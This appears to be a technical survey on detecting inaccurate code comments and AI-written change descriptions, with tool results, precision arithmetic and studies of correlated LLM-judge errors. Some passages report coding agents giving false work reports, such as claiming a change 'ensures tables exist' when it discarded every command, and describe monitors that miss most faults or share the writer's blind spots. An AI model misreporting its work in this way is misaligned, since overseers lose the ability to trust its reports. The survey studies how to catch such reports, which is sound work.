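A program can check a claim of "no change in behaviour" by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. One difference refutes the claim, but matching outputs support it only for the inputs tried. For example, a test with a fast server would miss the new time limit in the download code. A test with a fake server that takes ten seconds to reply would reveal it, because the old code would return the file and the new code would give up.

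Checking a claim such as "twice as fast" requires a benchmark, which times both versions of the code on the same task. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one. Timings vary from run to run, so the checker has to repeat them on the same machine. The result also depends on the task the checker chooses, since a function that is twice as fast on a million records may be no faster on ten. None of the tools below checks claims about speed.

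### Random tests for comments about null

The first tool of this kind, *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012), could test only Java comments about null values. If a negative word such as "not" appeared within three words of "null", the rule was that the method should stop with an error (an exception) when it received a null input. Otherwise, the method should run normally. A modified version of Randoop, a program that calls methods in random sequences, then tried the methods with null inputs for an hour per project.

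In JodaTime, a library for dates, a comment described one input as "not null", but the method accepted null. The developers corrected the comment.

Across seven projects, the alerts divided as follows:

| Result of the test | Real inconsistencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No exception, although the comment implied one | 22 | 8 |
| A different exception from the one in the comment | 3 | 1 |
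| An exception, although the comment allowed null | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 29 | 39 |

Overall precision was 43%, though the conference slides by Tan and colleagues list 28 real inconsistencies and 40 false alarms, which gives 41%. Precision was 73% for missing exceptions but only 12% for unexpected ones, probably because a program can crash for many reasons unrelated to the comment. The tool interpreted at least 97% of the comments correctly in each project's sample. Misinterpreted comments on the tested method caused only 11 of the 39 false alarms. Most of the others occurred because the tool lacked information about another input or about another method that the test had called first.

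### Tests written by a language model

A language model can write tests for a much wider range of statements. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, did this for comments that were themselves written by AI. They first had three models describe 180 Java methods, and found false statements in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments and a third of GPT-3.5's. They then used GPT-3.5 to check its own comments:

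1. The model reads the comment and the method's name and inputs, but not its code. It lists testable properties in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that".
2. It writes three tests for each property, using existing tests of the same class as examples.
3. The checker runs the tests and ignores any that do not compile.

Hiding the code matters, because a model that saw it might test what the code does instead of what the comment claims.

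The checker combines the results into a score,

*n*ₚ − *w* *n*_f,

where *n*ₚ is the number of tests that pass, *n*_f is the number that fail, and *w* is the weight of a failure. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a test passes with probability *p*₁ if the comment is accurate and with a lower probability *p*₂ if it is not. If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by *p*₁/*p*₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂). Taking logarithms gives the score above, with

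*w* = log((1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *p*₁)) / log(*p*₁/*p*₂).

(The paper prints this ratio inverted, but its experiments set *w* directly.) If *p*₁ were 80% and *p*₂ were 60%, a failure would count about 2.4 times as much as a pass. In practice, the score worked best when *w* was above 10, which made passes little more than a tiebreaker. Kang and colleagues explain that one false statement makes a comment inaccurate, no matter how many tests of its other statements pass.

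On 141 comments whose accuracy was clear, the ROC-AUC was 67%, where 50% is chance. One threshold would remove 46% of the inaccurate comments and 28% of the accurate ones. These results exclude comments whose errors a test could hardly reveal, such as a wrong account of a method's purpose. Nine other methods, including DocChecker, Panthaplackel and colleagues' network, and asking GPT-3.5 directly, showed no statistically significant relationship with accuracy, though a sample of 141 may be too small to detect a weak one.

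When this approach works, the developer gets concrete evidence. According to one comment, a method returns null for an unknown column, but the test produced an `UnknownKeyException`. However, some tests fail even when the comment is accurate. One method was described only as "deprecated" and liable to disappear in future. The model generated the unsupported property that calling it would have no effect, and the test failed because the method still worked. In another case, nearly all the tests failed because they needed a file that did not exist.

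### Recording the behaviour first

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) reverses the order by running the code first. EvoSuite, a conventional test generator, calls a method with various inputs and records what it returns. GPT-3.5 then checks whether the documentation agrees with each recorded result. For example, the researchers planted a bug in a method that should extract the package name "line" from "line.separator", and it returned "ine". The model only has to identify "ine" as wrong, not write a working test.

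METAMON queries a model five times about each result, then five more times about its opposite ("the method does not return 'ine'"). A reliable model should give opposite answers to the two questions. METAMON averages the answers into a score from −1 to 1 and raises an alert if the score is negative. Without the reversed question, negative scores were no better than chance at picking out wrong results.

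The test set had 9,482 pairs of documentation and recorded results, and in half of them planted bugs had made the recorded result wrong. METAMON had 72% precision and a 48% detection rate. A stricter threshold of −0.4 raised precision to 93% but lowered the detection rate to 20%. The most common score was zero, meaning that the model's answers were inconclusive or cancelled out. Lee and colleagues examined 21 wrong results that METAMON had accepted with high confidence, and attributed 16 to poor reasoning by GPT-3.5, which in one case treated one half as less than one third. A current model would be unlikely to make that mistake.

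This design could be adapted to commits. A checker could record the results of calls to the old version, rerun the same calls on the new version, and ask a model whether the description accounts for each difference. Unlike tests written from the description, this comparison could reveal changes the description omits, including the new time limit if one of the calls involved a slow server.

### Writing the code a second time

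CASCADE, a tool by Kiecker and colleagues, also writes tests from documentation, but it can filter out bad ones. A language model rewrites the method from its documentation without seeing the original body, and CASCADE runs the tests on both versions. If a test fails on the real code but passes on the rewritten code, the test and the rewritten code, which were generated separately from the documentation, both conflict with the real code. If a test fails on both versions, it is probably wrong, and CASCADE ignores it.

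CASCADE also raises no alert for a method if any test passes on the real code but fails on the rewritten code, because the rewritten code is then suspect. The table shows the effect of each condition on the 71 inconsistent Java methods and their 71 corrected versions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model.

| Condition for an alert | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails on the real code | 60% | 59% |
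| The same test also passes on the rewritten code | 85% | 24% |
| In addition, no test passes only on the real code | 88% | 21% |

When only one method in ten was inconsistent, CASCADE's precision fell to 39%. The most precise direct prompt to the same model reached 20% but found 46% of the inconsistencies. Running the code therefore about doubled the precision but reduced the number of inconsistencies found by more than half.

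CASCADE raised 74 alerts on nine real projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with the older GPT-4o mini, and 30 of the alerts (41%) were correct. The researchers considered 17 of the 30 too minor to report. Of the 13 they reported, 10 have been fixed. Many false alarms occurred because the tests and the rewritten code, both written by the same model, shared a wrong assumption, often about something the documentation didn't specify.

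### Running a judge's proposed fix

In their 2026 study, Jin and Chen ran code to correct the judges, which had often rejected working programs. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

| Original | Fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, since the fix was unnecessary |
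| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice; keep the rejection if this settles nothing |

The next table averages the results for five models.

| Benchmark | Correct code rejected, before and after | Buggy code accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
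| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the wrong rejections and let through only slightly more buggy code. The comparison isn't exact, because the "before" and "after" figures probably come from separate runs. On two benchmarks, Gemini accepted buggy code less often after filtering, which can't be the filter's effect because it only turns rejections into acceptances.

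A bigger problem is that the filter has access to the benchmarks' tests, which largely define which programs are correct. Anyone who has those tests could run them without using a judge. A claim in a commit message rarely comes with its own tests, so the improvement would probably be smaller there.

Jin and Chen also suggest making a judge support each objection with a specific input and output, which would suit descriptions better. If the objection is that failed downloads do not log a warning, the judge should supply a failing download that the checker can run before looking at the log. Objections that nobody can reproduce could go to the bottom of the list.

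### Predicting test results by reading

Running a project's code often requires installing the right versions of dozens of other programs. Ugare and Chandra, of Meta, studied whether an agent can do without running the code. Their agent compares two patches (code changes) for the same bug and predicts whether the project's tests would give the same results for both. It can search and read the whole repository, including the tests, but cannot run any of the project's code.

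The agent has to fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing what happens in each test under each patch, and either identifying a test whose result differs or concluding that there is none. In one case from the web framework Django, a patch contained a call to `format()`, which looks like a standard Python function. An agent without the template assumed it was the standard function and judged the two patches equivalent. The agent with the template looked up the name and found that `format()` in that file is Django's own function, which expects a date and would crash on the number it received.

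On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 78.2% of the time without the template and 88.8% with it, but using the template took nearly three times as many steps. The percentages imply that 12 of the remaining 19 errors were pairs it wrongly called equivalent. A second test compared 200 patches by a coding agent, half of them correct, with the developers' own solutions. Predictions made with the template matched the real test results for 93.0% of the patches, compared with 87.0% without it and 86.0% for a single prompt.

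Most errors in the second test were of three kinds. The agent assumed what a function did without fully tracing it, guessed what an outside library function did from its name because the source code was not available, or noticed a real difference between the patches but dismissed it as irrelevant. A template can also make a mistake look more credible. In a separate test on questions about code, the agent carefully traced five functions but overlooked later code that already handled the problem, and gave a confident wrong answer.

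Neither evaluation involved change descriptions. The agent was given the tests, whereas a checker would first need a model to turn each claim into a test. Generating a test and then predicting its result would avoid building the project, but misreading the claim or mispredicting the result could cause a false alarm.

### Rebuilding the change from its description

Perhaps a model can recreate a change from an accurate description alone. A checker could then compare the result with the real change. For the download commit, the recreated code would log warnings and probably keep the 30-second limit, so the comparison would reveal both the over-claim and the omission. It would also show harmless differences, such as a pause between attempts.

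Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tested something similar, but for another purpose. They wanted to extract specifications from sessions in which developers had worked with an AI agent. One model writes a specification from the conversation and the code, and a second agent rebuilds the change from the specification and the old repository. The rebuilt code gets a score from 0 to 6,

score = 3*t* + 2*c* + *a*,

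where *t* is the share of tests from the session that pass, *c* is the share of separately extracted requirements that the code meets, and *a* is 1 if a model judges that the code fits the developer's intent and 0 otherwise.

On 72 sessions from one company, rebuilds from the extracted specifications scored 5.06 on average. The average rose to 5.74 when a model revised the weaker specifications up to three times and the researchers kept the best version of each. Rebuilds from the developers' change descriptions scored 4.23, and only half passed the model's overall judgement.

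These results count against using a failed rebuild as evidence that a description is false. In the paper's main example, a developer's summary correctly described a new way of deleting old records, but its rebuild scored 0.5. The summary left out details that a reviewer could see in the code, such as the difference between a failed read and a failed delete. If most of the developers' descriptions were accurate, a checker that flagged every description whose rebuild failed the overall judgement would flag nearly half of the accurate ones.

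Paltenghi and Chandra never tested a description they knew to be false. Their control experiments changed the code but not the text, so they show that the scoring can recognize wrong code but do not show that a rebuild would expose a wrong description. Repeating the rebuild might not help either. When two rebuilds from the same specification both failed, their code was almost as similar to each other as when both succeeded, which suggests that the agent tends to fill the same gap in the same wrong way.

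A rebuild may still be useful because each difference between it and the real change is a possible over-claim or omission, which a judge could check against the description and the diff. Nobody seems to have measured how many of those differences would matter.

### Wrong tests, broken builds and general claims

Generated tests are often wrong. CASCADE produced about eight per method, and on average two of them failed on both the real and the rewritten code. Only 0.4 per method failed on the real code but passed on the rewritten code, the pattern that indicates an inconsistency. A checker that treated every failed test as a false claim would therefore raise mostly false alarms.

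A passing test can mislead too. In the AfterVibe study, the tests taken from the sessions passed on the old code in 58% of cases. Many only confirmed that the program could be built, so they could not show that the change had done anything. A checker therefore needs to run its tests on the code from both before and after the change.

Many projects are hard to run. Kiecker and colleagues found 107 inconsistent methods but could run the code for only 71, despite considerable effort. Paltenghi and Chandra lost 41 of 122 sessions to crashes and timeouts in their own testing system. Four more sessions failed because the tests relied on software from the developer's machine, although the code was fine. A checker for change descriptions would have to build two versions of each project in isolation, since a pull request from a stranger may contain malicious code.

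Even a correct test covers only the cases it tries. "Never returns an empty list" is a claim about every possible input, so one failing test refutes it, but even a thousand passing tests don't prove it. Running the code is therefore better for finding false claims than for confirming true ones.

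## What the alerts are worth when false descriptions are rare

On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where 38% of the commit messages are false by design, 82% of gpt-oss-20B's alerts were correct. If real descriptions are false much less often, most of the model's alerts on them will be wrong.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Correct alerts then make up *bd* of all descriptions and false alerts make up (1 − *b*)*f*, so

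precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Take 100,000 pull requests by AI agents and a base rate of 1.7%, the share that Gong and colleagues' similarity score flagged. With gpt-oss-20B's corrected rates from the commit-message benchmark (79.9% detection, 10.9% false alarms), the numbers are:

- 1,700 descriptions are inconsistent. The checker flags about 1,360 of them and misses 340.
- 98,300 descriptions are consistent. The checker flags about 10,700 of them.

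Only 11% of the roughly 12,000 alerts are correct. The same checker looks much better when false descriptions are common:

| Base rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1,360 | 10,680 | 11% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 10,320 | 28% |
| 20% | 15,980 | 8,690 | 65% |
| 38% (the benchmark) | 30,610 | 6,700 | 82% |

An alert multiplies the odds that a description is inconsistent by *d*/*f*, which is about 7.4 here. At a base rate of 1.7%, the odds start at 1 to 58, so an alert raises them to about 1 to 8.

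For half the alerts to be correct at this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be

*f* = *bd* / (1 − *b*) = 1.4%,

about an eighth of what it is. Better detection would hardly help. A checker that found every inconsistent description but still flagged 10.9% of the consistent ones would have a precision of 14%.

Some set-ups have fewer false alarms. With two worked examples in the prompt (74.5% detection, 6.4% false alarms), gpt-oss-20B's precision would be 17% at the same base rate of 1.7%. A newer checker, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to compare coding agents' reports to their users with the records of what the agents did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* gives its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) as 93% on 419 real reports. A detection rate of 91% with a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce that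 score. If a checker did as well on pull-request descriptions, about a quarter of its alerts would be correct at the 1.7% base rate.

Requiring two models to agree probably helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If two checkers as good as gpt-oss-20B made independent mistakes, 48% of the descriptions that both flagged would be inconsistent. But the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested often raised false alarms on the same commits. Given their false-alarm rates, independent errors would have led all six to flag the same consistent commit about 0.2 times in the whole benchmark, but this happened 235 times. Some of those commits may be mislabeled, but models also tend to make mistakes on the same messages.

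### How rare false descriptions are

Published base rates range from under 2% to 60%:

| Source | Text | What counts as inconsistent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, similarity score | Agents' pull-request descriptions | Score below 0.61 | 1.7% |
| Gong and colleagues, embedding model | The same descriptions | Low similarity of meaning | 60.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Documentation of functions | An error that people confirmed after DocPrism flagged it | At least 11% |
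| Liu and colleagues | Commit messages by three small models | A hallucination that people found | 14–22% |
| *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* | Agents' reports to their users | At least one false or unsupported claim that people found | 37.2% |

The first two rows cover the same 23,247 pull requests, so the detector alone accounts for the difference between 1.7% and 60%. Both figures are flag rates, not true base rates, and people disagreed with most of the embedding model's alerts. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also measured how similar agents' descriptions are to their diffs, and concluded that the descriptions are generally coherent with the code. Researchers can apparently use a similarity measure to conclude that descriptions are coherent or inconsistent, depending on where they set the threshold.

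The 1.7% and 37.2% figures differ mainly because they use different definitions. Gong and colleagues counted descriptions that were clearly wrong as a whole. In the study of work reports, one unsupported claim about code, test runs or results was enough. One agent in that study tried to repair a database and reported that its change "ensures tables exist", but the new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A description with that sentence would probably pass Gong and colleagues' score, since the agent did edit the right kind of file for the right kind of task.

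The base rate and the error rates in the formula have to use the same definition of a false description. The 37.2% uses a wider definition than gpt-oss-20B's detection rate does, so the 81% precision they give together is not valid. The wider definition adds errors like the database claim, which a model with only the diff may well miss.

The base rate of inconsistent descriptions also varies between agents. If the similarity score's flag rates were the true base rates (8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin), 41% of gpt-oss-20B's alerts would be correct for Copilot but only 3% for Devin. These figures assume that gpt-oss-20B makes errors at the same rate on both agents' descriptions.

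### Reading the alerts costs more than raising them

Running a checker on 100,000 descriptions costs about $900 at the $0.009 per check that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report for HalluJudge. People then have to read 12,000 alerts, which would take 1,000 to 3,000 hours at Xu and colleagues' 5 to 15 minutes each. That time costs $60,000 to $180,000 at an assumed $60 an hour, so the model adds little to the total cost. Reading alerts on pull requests would take longer, because pull requests are usually larger than single functions.

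With the checker, finding each inconsistent description would take between 44 minutes and a little over two hours of reading. Someone reading pull requests at random would go through 59 descriptions on average to find one, which would take 5 to 15 hours at the same speed. An 11% precision is therefore useful to someone who has already decided to look for false descriptions.

Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false description does if nobody looks for it. In the study of work reports, resolving a false claim after a user had challenged it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, which excludes the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Still, an hour or two of reading is a lot of time to spend preventing a problem of this size, though it would be little for preventing an attack like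 the one on event-stream.

Gong and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the time lost to an inconsistent description, about 40 hours per pull request. Flagged pull requests that maintainers eventually merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. But most of this is waiting time, when nobody is working on the pull request. The pattern also reverses for Copilot, whose flagged pull requests took less time to merge than its others (24.0 hours against 70.2), although only eight of the flagged ones were merged.

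### How many false alarms developers accept

Google has published its experience with static analysis tools, which look for likely bugs by examining code without running it. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the company tried three times to get its programmers to use FindBugs, a bug finder for Java:

1. In 2006, FindBugs began to examine the whole codebase every night and list its findings on a web page. Few people looked at the page because it was not part of their usual work.
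2. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and reported the most important ones. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%.
3. Finally, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments on proposed changes. False alarms led developers to lose confidence in it, and Google dropped the integration in 2011.

Google's next system, Tricorder, also shows warnings during code review, but no more than 10% of a check's warnings may be "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer did nothing useful. This includes true warnings that the developer misunderstood, but not false warnings that led the developer to make the code clearer. Each warning has a "Not useful" button and a "Please fix" button. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of the clicks on the two buttons, the Tricorder team switches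 the analyzer off until its author improves it. In a book chapter on static analysis, Google puts the overall rate of effective false positives just below 5%.

At a base rate of 1.7%, a description checker with gpt-oss-20B's detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of 0.15% for 90% of its alerts to be correct. gpt-oss-20B's actual false-alarm rate is about 70 times that. In January 2018, Tricorder examined around 50,000 changes a day and received 250 "Not useful" clicks. At that volume, gpt-oss-20B would raise about 5,300 false alerts a day.

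Google's 10% is a company policy, not an experimental finding about how many false alarms people tolerate. Developers might accept more false alarms about descriptions, because rewording a sentence is quicker and less risky than changing code. A true sentence that a checker misinterprets may also be unclear to human readers. If the author clarifies it in response, the alert would count as useful by Google's definition. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. An auditor whose job is to read alerts can tolerate many more false ones than a programmer who wants to finish a change.

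### Stopping a change because of its description

A wrong warning takes some of the author's attention. Wrongly blocking a change is worse, because the author can't continue until somebody overrides the check or edits the text. Google therefore allows no effective false positives in checks that stop the code from compiling. A blocking check that used gpt-oss-20B would stop about one in nine changes with accurate descriptions.

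If the author is an AI agent, it might rewrite every description the checker flags. In the example, it would then rewrite 10,700 accurate descriptions along with 1,360 inaccurate ones.

Rules with almost no false alarms can block changes safely. Google already has one for change descriptions, which stops a commit if the message contains the words "DO NOT SUBMIT". Another of its built-in checks can require test files to accompany the code. A project could also block descriptions that are empty or contain known placeholder text. It could perhaps block those with a fixed field such as "Tests added: yes" when the diff contains no test file, since checking a fixed field doesn't require interpreting ordinary sentences. A language model's output is better suited to a warning that the author can dismiss.

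### Correcting the flag rate

Some audits only have to estimate how often descriptions are false, without identifying which ones. That estimate is enough for choosing between coding agents or checking whether a new version of an agent writes false descriptions less often.

The flag rate is a bad estimate. In the example it is 12.0%, seven times the true base rate, because most of the alerts are false. But if the error rates are known, the base rate follows from the flag rate. The flag rate *p* is the sum of correct and false alerts,

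*p* = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*,

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. Using unrounded rates, the example gives

(12.03% − 10.86%) / (79.92% − 10.86%) = 1.7%,

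as it should.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for LLM judges in general. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts gave biased estimates of how often each of six chatbots won, and the correction reduced the bias for all six. The correction also works when the base rate in the test data differs from the real one, provided the two error rates stay the same. The benchmark's 38% share of false messages would therefore not by itself make the correction invalid.

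### Small errors in the false-alarm rate

When false descriptions are rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. The table shows what an auditor would conclude from the same flag rate of 12.03% for different assumed values of *f*.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 9% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
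| 10.86% | 1.7% |
| 12% | 0.05% |
| 13% | −1.4% |

If the checker really flags 12% of accurate descriptions, nearly all its alerts are false alarms and hardly any descriptions are inconsistent. The detection rate matters much less. The estimated share of inconsistent descriptions would be 2.0% with a detection rate of 70% and 1.5% with a rate of 90%.

An auditor could measure the false-alarm rate on a sample of real descriptions. With 500 accurate descriptions, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points, so the base rate could be anywhere between zero and 5%. The benchmark has 32,160 consistent commits, which would reduce the margin to about a third of a point. But their messages were written by human developers and then filtered, so the false-alarm rate measured on them could easily be off by a point or more for agents' pull requests.

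The correction sometimes gives impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend items that are missing from a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative results with zero. This avoids impossible figures, but a reader could mistake such a zero for evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

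A judge that misses most errors causes a different problem, because its low flag rate is no sign that an agent's descriptions are accurate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions for real customers and caught only about a fifth of the fault types. On one set of conversations it raised no alerts, so there was nothing to correct. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true share of faulty cases could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its exact error rates.

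### Comparing two agents

Comparing agents is even riskier, because a checker may make more mistakes on one agent's descriptions than on another's. Suppose two agents both write inconsistent descriptions 1.7% of the time. The checker wrongly flags 10% of the first agent's accurate descriptions and 12% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer ones. If an auditor assumes a false-positive rate of 10.86% for both, the corrected estimates are 0.5% for the first agent and 3.3% for the second, which makes the second seem about seven times as unreliable.

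Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences than this. The paper uses Youden's *J*, which is *d* − *f* for a description checker. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by *J*, so a weak judge magnifies it.

Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. For another judge, Gemma 4, the values were 0.53 and 0.18. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

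gpt-oss-20B's *J* on the commit-message benchmark is 0.69, well above these. That protects against the magnification but not against the mismatch itself, as the example with the two agents shows. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before anyone shares error rates between them, which uses up some of the labels that sharing was supposed to save.

### Labelling a random sample by hand

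If people have to label descriptions anyway, they could skip the checker and label a random sample. The number needed for a margin of error *m* with 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *b*(1 − *b*) / *m*².

Estimating a base rate of 1.7% to within half a percentage point requires checking about 2,600 descriptions, which takes 210 to 640 hours at 5 to 15 minutes each.

To reach the same margin with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the auditor would need far more descriptions. They would have to measure the false-alarm rate on about 30,000 accurate ones, even if the checker had run on an unlimited number of pull requests.

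Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction needs fewer labels than a random sample. It does best when about half the items are positive, and worst when positives are very rare or very common. Their condition implies that, at a base rate of 1.7%, a judge equally accurate on positives and negatives would have to be correct about 98.4% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough to beat hand-labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

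### Using the checker to choose the sample

A random sample of 2,600 descriptions contains only about 44 inconsistent ones, so people spend nearly all their time on accurate descriptions. A checker can reduce this waste without anyone having to trust its error rates:

1. Run the checker on all 100,000 descriptions.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged descriptions and another from the rest.
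3. Have people label both samples without seeing the checker's verdicts.
4. Multiply the share of inconsistent descriptions in each sample by the size of the group it came from, and add the results.

In the example, the most efficient split is about 540 flagged descriptions and 780 unflagged ones. People should find roughly 61 inconsistent descriptions in the first sample and 3 in the second. The estimated base rate is then

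12.03% × 61/540 + 87.97% × 3/780 = 1.7%.

This takes about 1,320 labels, half as many as a simple random sample needs for the same nominal margin of half a point. It also measures the checker's precision directly and roughly estimates how many inconsistent descriptions the checker missed.

The calculation does not use the checker's detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a checker that performed worse than expected would widen the estimate's margin of error but would not bias it. The auditor has to label the unflagged sample as well, because labelling only the alerts would give only a lower limit for the base rate.

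The estimate's weak point is that the unflagged sample contains only three cases. Each one adds 0.11 percentage points to the estimate, and with so few, the real margin of error is wider above the estimate than below it. An auditor who suspects that the checker misses many cases should label fewer items from the flagged group and more from the unflagged one.

Most of the reduction in labeling comes from choosing which descriptions to label. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which labels a random sample and uses the checker's verdicts only to adjust the result. It was more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when judges were poor. But with gpt-oss-20B's rates and a base rate of 1.7%, it would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 8%, because a random sample contains so few inconsistent descriptions.

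To compare agents, an auditor needs a separate sample for each, and the number of labels required depends on how far apart their inconsistency rates are. If Copilot's descriptions really were inconsistent 8.7% of the time and Devin's 0.4%, 200 random descriptions from each would show the difference, with about 17 inconsistent descriptions from Copilot and 1 from Devin. Distinguishing an agent with a rate of 1.7% from one with a rate of 1.2% would take thousands of labels per agent.

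Human labellers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly call 1% of accurate descriptions inconsistent, a true base rate of 1.7% appears as almost 2.7%, and a larger sample would not remove the error. A second person should therefore check every description that the first calls inconsistent. In this design, that is about 64 descriptions, or 5 to 16 hours of extra work.

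## Whether a checker can be trusted on AI-written descriptions

Current language models are better checkers than most of those described so far. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's experiment with six newer models. The models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs. Farrag also found that the original published code never ran the tests of one benchmark and that 79 programs counted as correct had defects, so some of the rejections that Jin and Chen counted as wrong were probably right.

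The programs in that experiment were short. Another difficulty is that an AI checker may make the same mistake about the code as the AI agent that wrote the description.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

Suppose an agent describes 1,000 changes and gets 100 wrong, and a checker misreads 50 of the same 1,000. The first number in each cell below applies if the two sets of mistakes are independent, and the second applies if they overlap as much as possible.

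| | Checker reads the code correctly | Checker misreads the code |
|---|---|---|
| Description is true | 855 / 900 | 45 / 0 |
| Description is false | 95 / 50 | 5 / 50 |

The checker judges 95% of the changes correctly whether the mistakes are independent or overlap. But when they overlap, its detection rate is 50% instead of 95%, and its precision is 100% instead of 68% because it raises no false alarms. Someone who examined only the alerts would therefore prefer the checker that misses half of the false descriptions.

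Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If the two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge the same true-or-false claims, and the correlation between their written answers averaged about 0.25. With that correlation, both models in the example would be wrong on about 21 changes, so the checker would detect 79 of the 100 false descriptions. The researchers did not test models judging text written by another model, where the correlation may be higher.

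Zhang and colleagues' benchmark shows the same pattern on commit messages. All six models in the benchmark missed the same 1,272 false messages. If the models' errors had been independent, their individual detection rates imply that all six would have missed only about 20 of the same messages. This is partly because some false messages are harder than others for any reader to detect.

Choosing a checker from a different company helps little. Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 8.9% for different-family pairs and 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs. Each model's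 accuracy matters too, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be the better choice.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models, even those from different companies, agreed on wrong answers more often. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

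Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models carried only as much information as two or three independent ones. On three datasets about whether statements fit together, the panel was at best 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member, and on two it was less accurate.

### Judging their own output

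Self-preference is the tendency of a model to rate its own output too favourably. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for it in a task with objective answers. Twelve models predicted whether programs would pass particular tests, without running the code. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to have wrongly predicted a pass for its own program as for an unrelated model's. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a few models showed no clear preference.

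GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct. These results are compatible because a model that recognizes most faults probably avoids them when it writes code, so the faults that remain are mostly ones it can't recognize.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give some support to this kind of explanation. They repeated earlier self-preference experiments but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that answer too. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant after this correction, though some models still preferred their own answers by a clear margin.

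In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author removed only about 8% of judges' bias towards their own work. This suggests that most of the bias doesn't come from knowing who wrote the answer.

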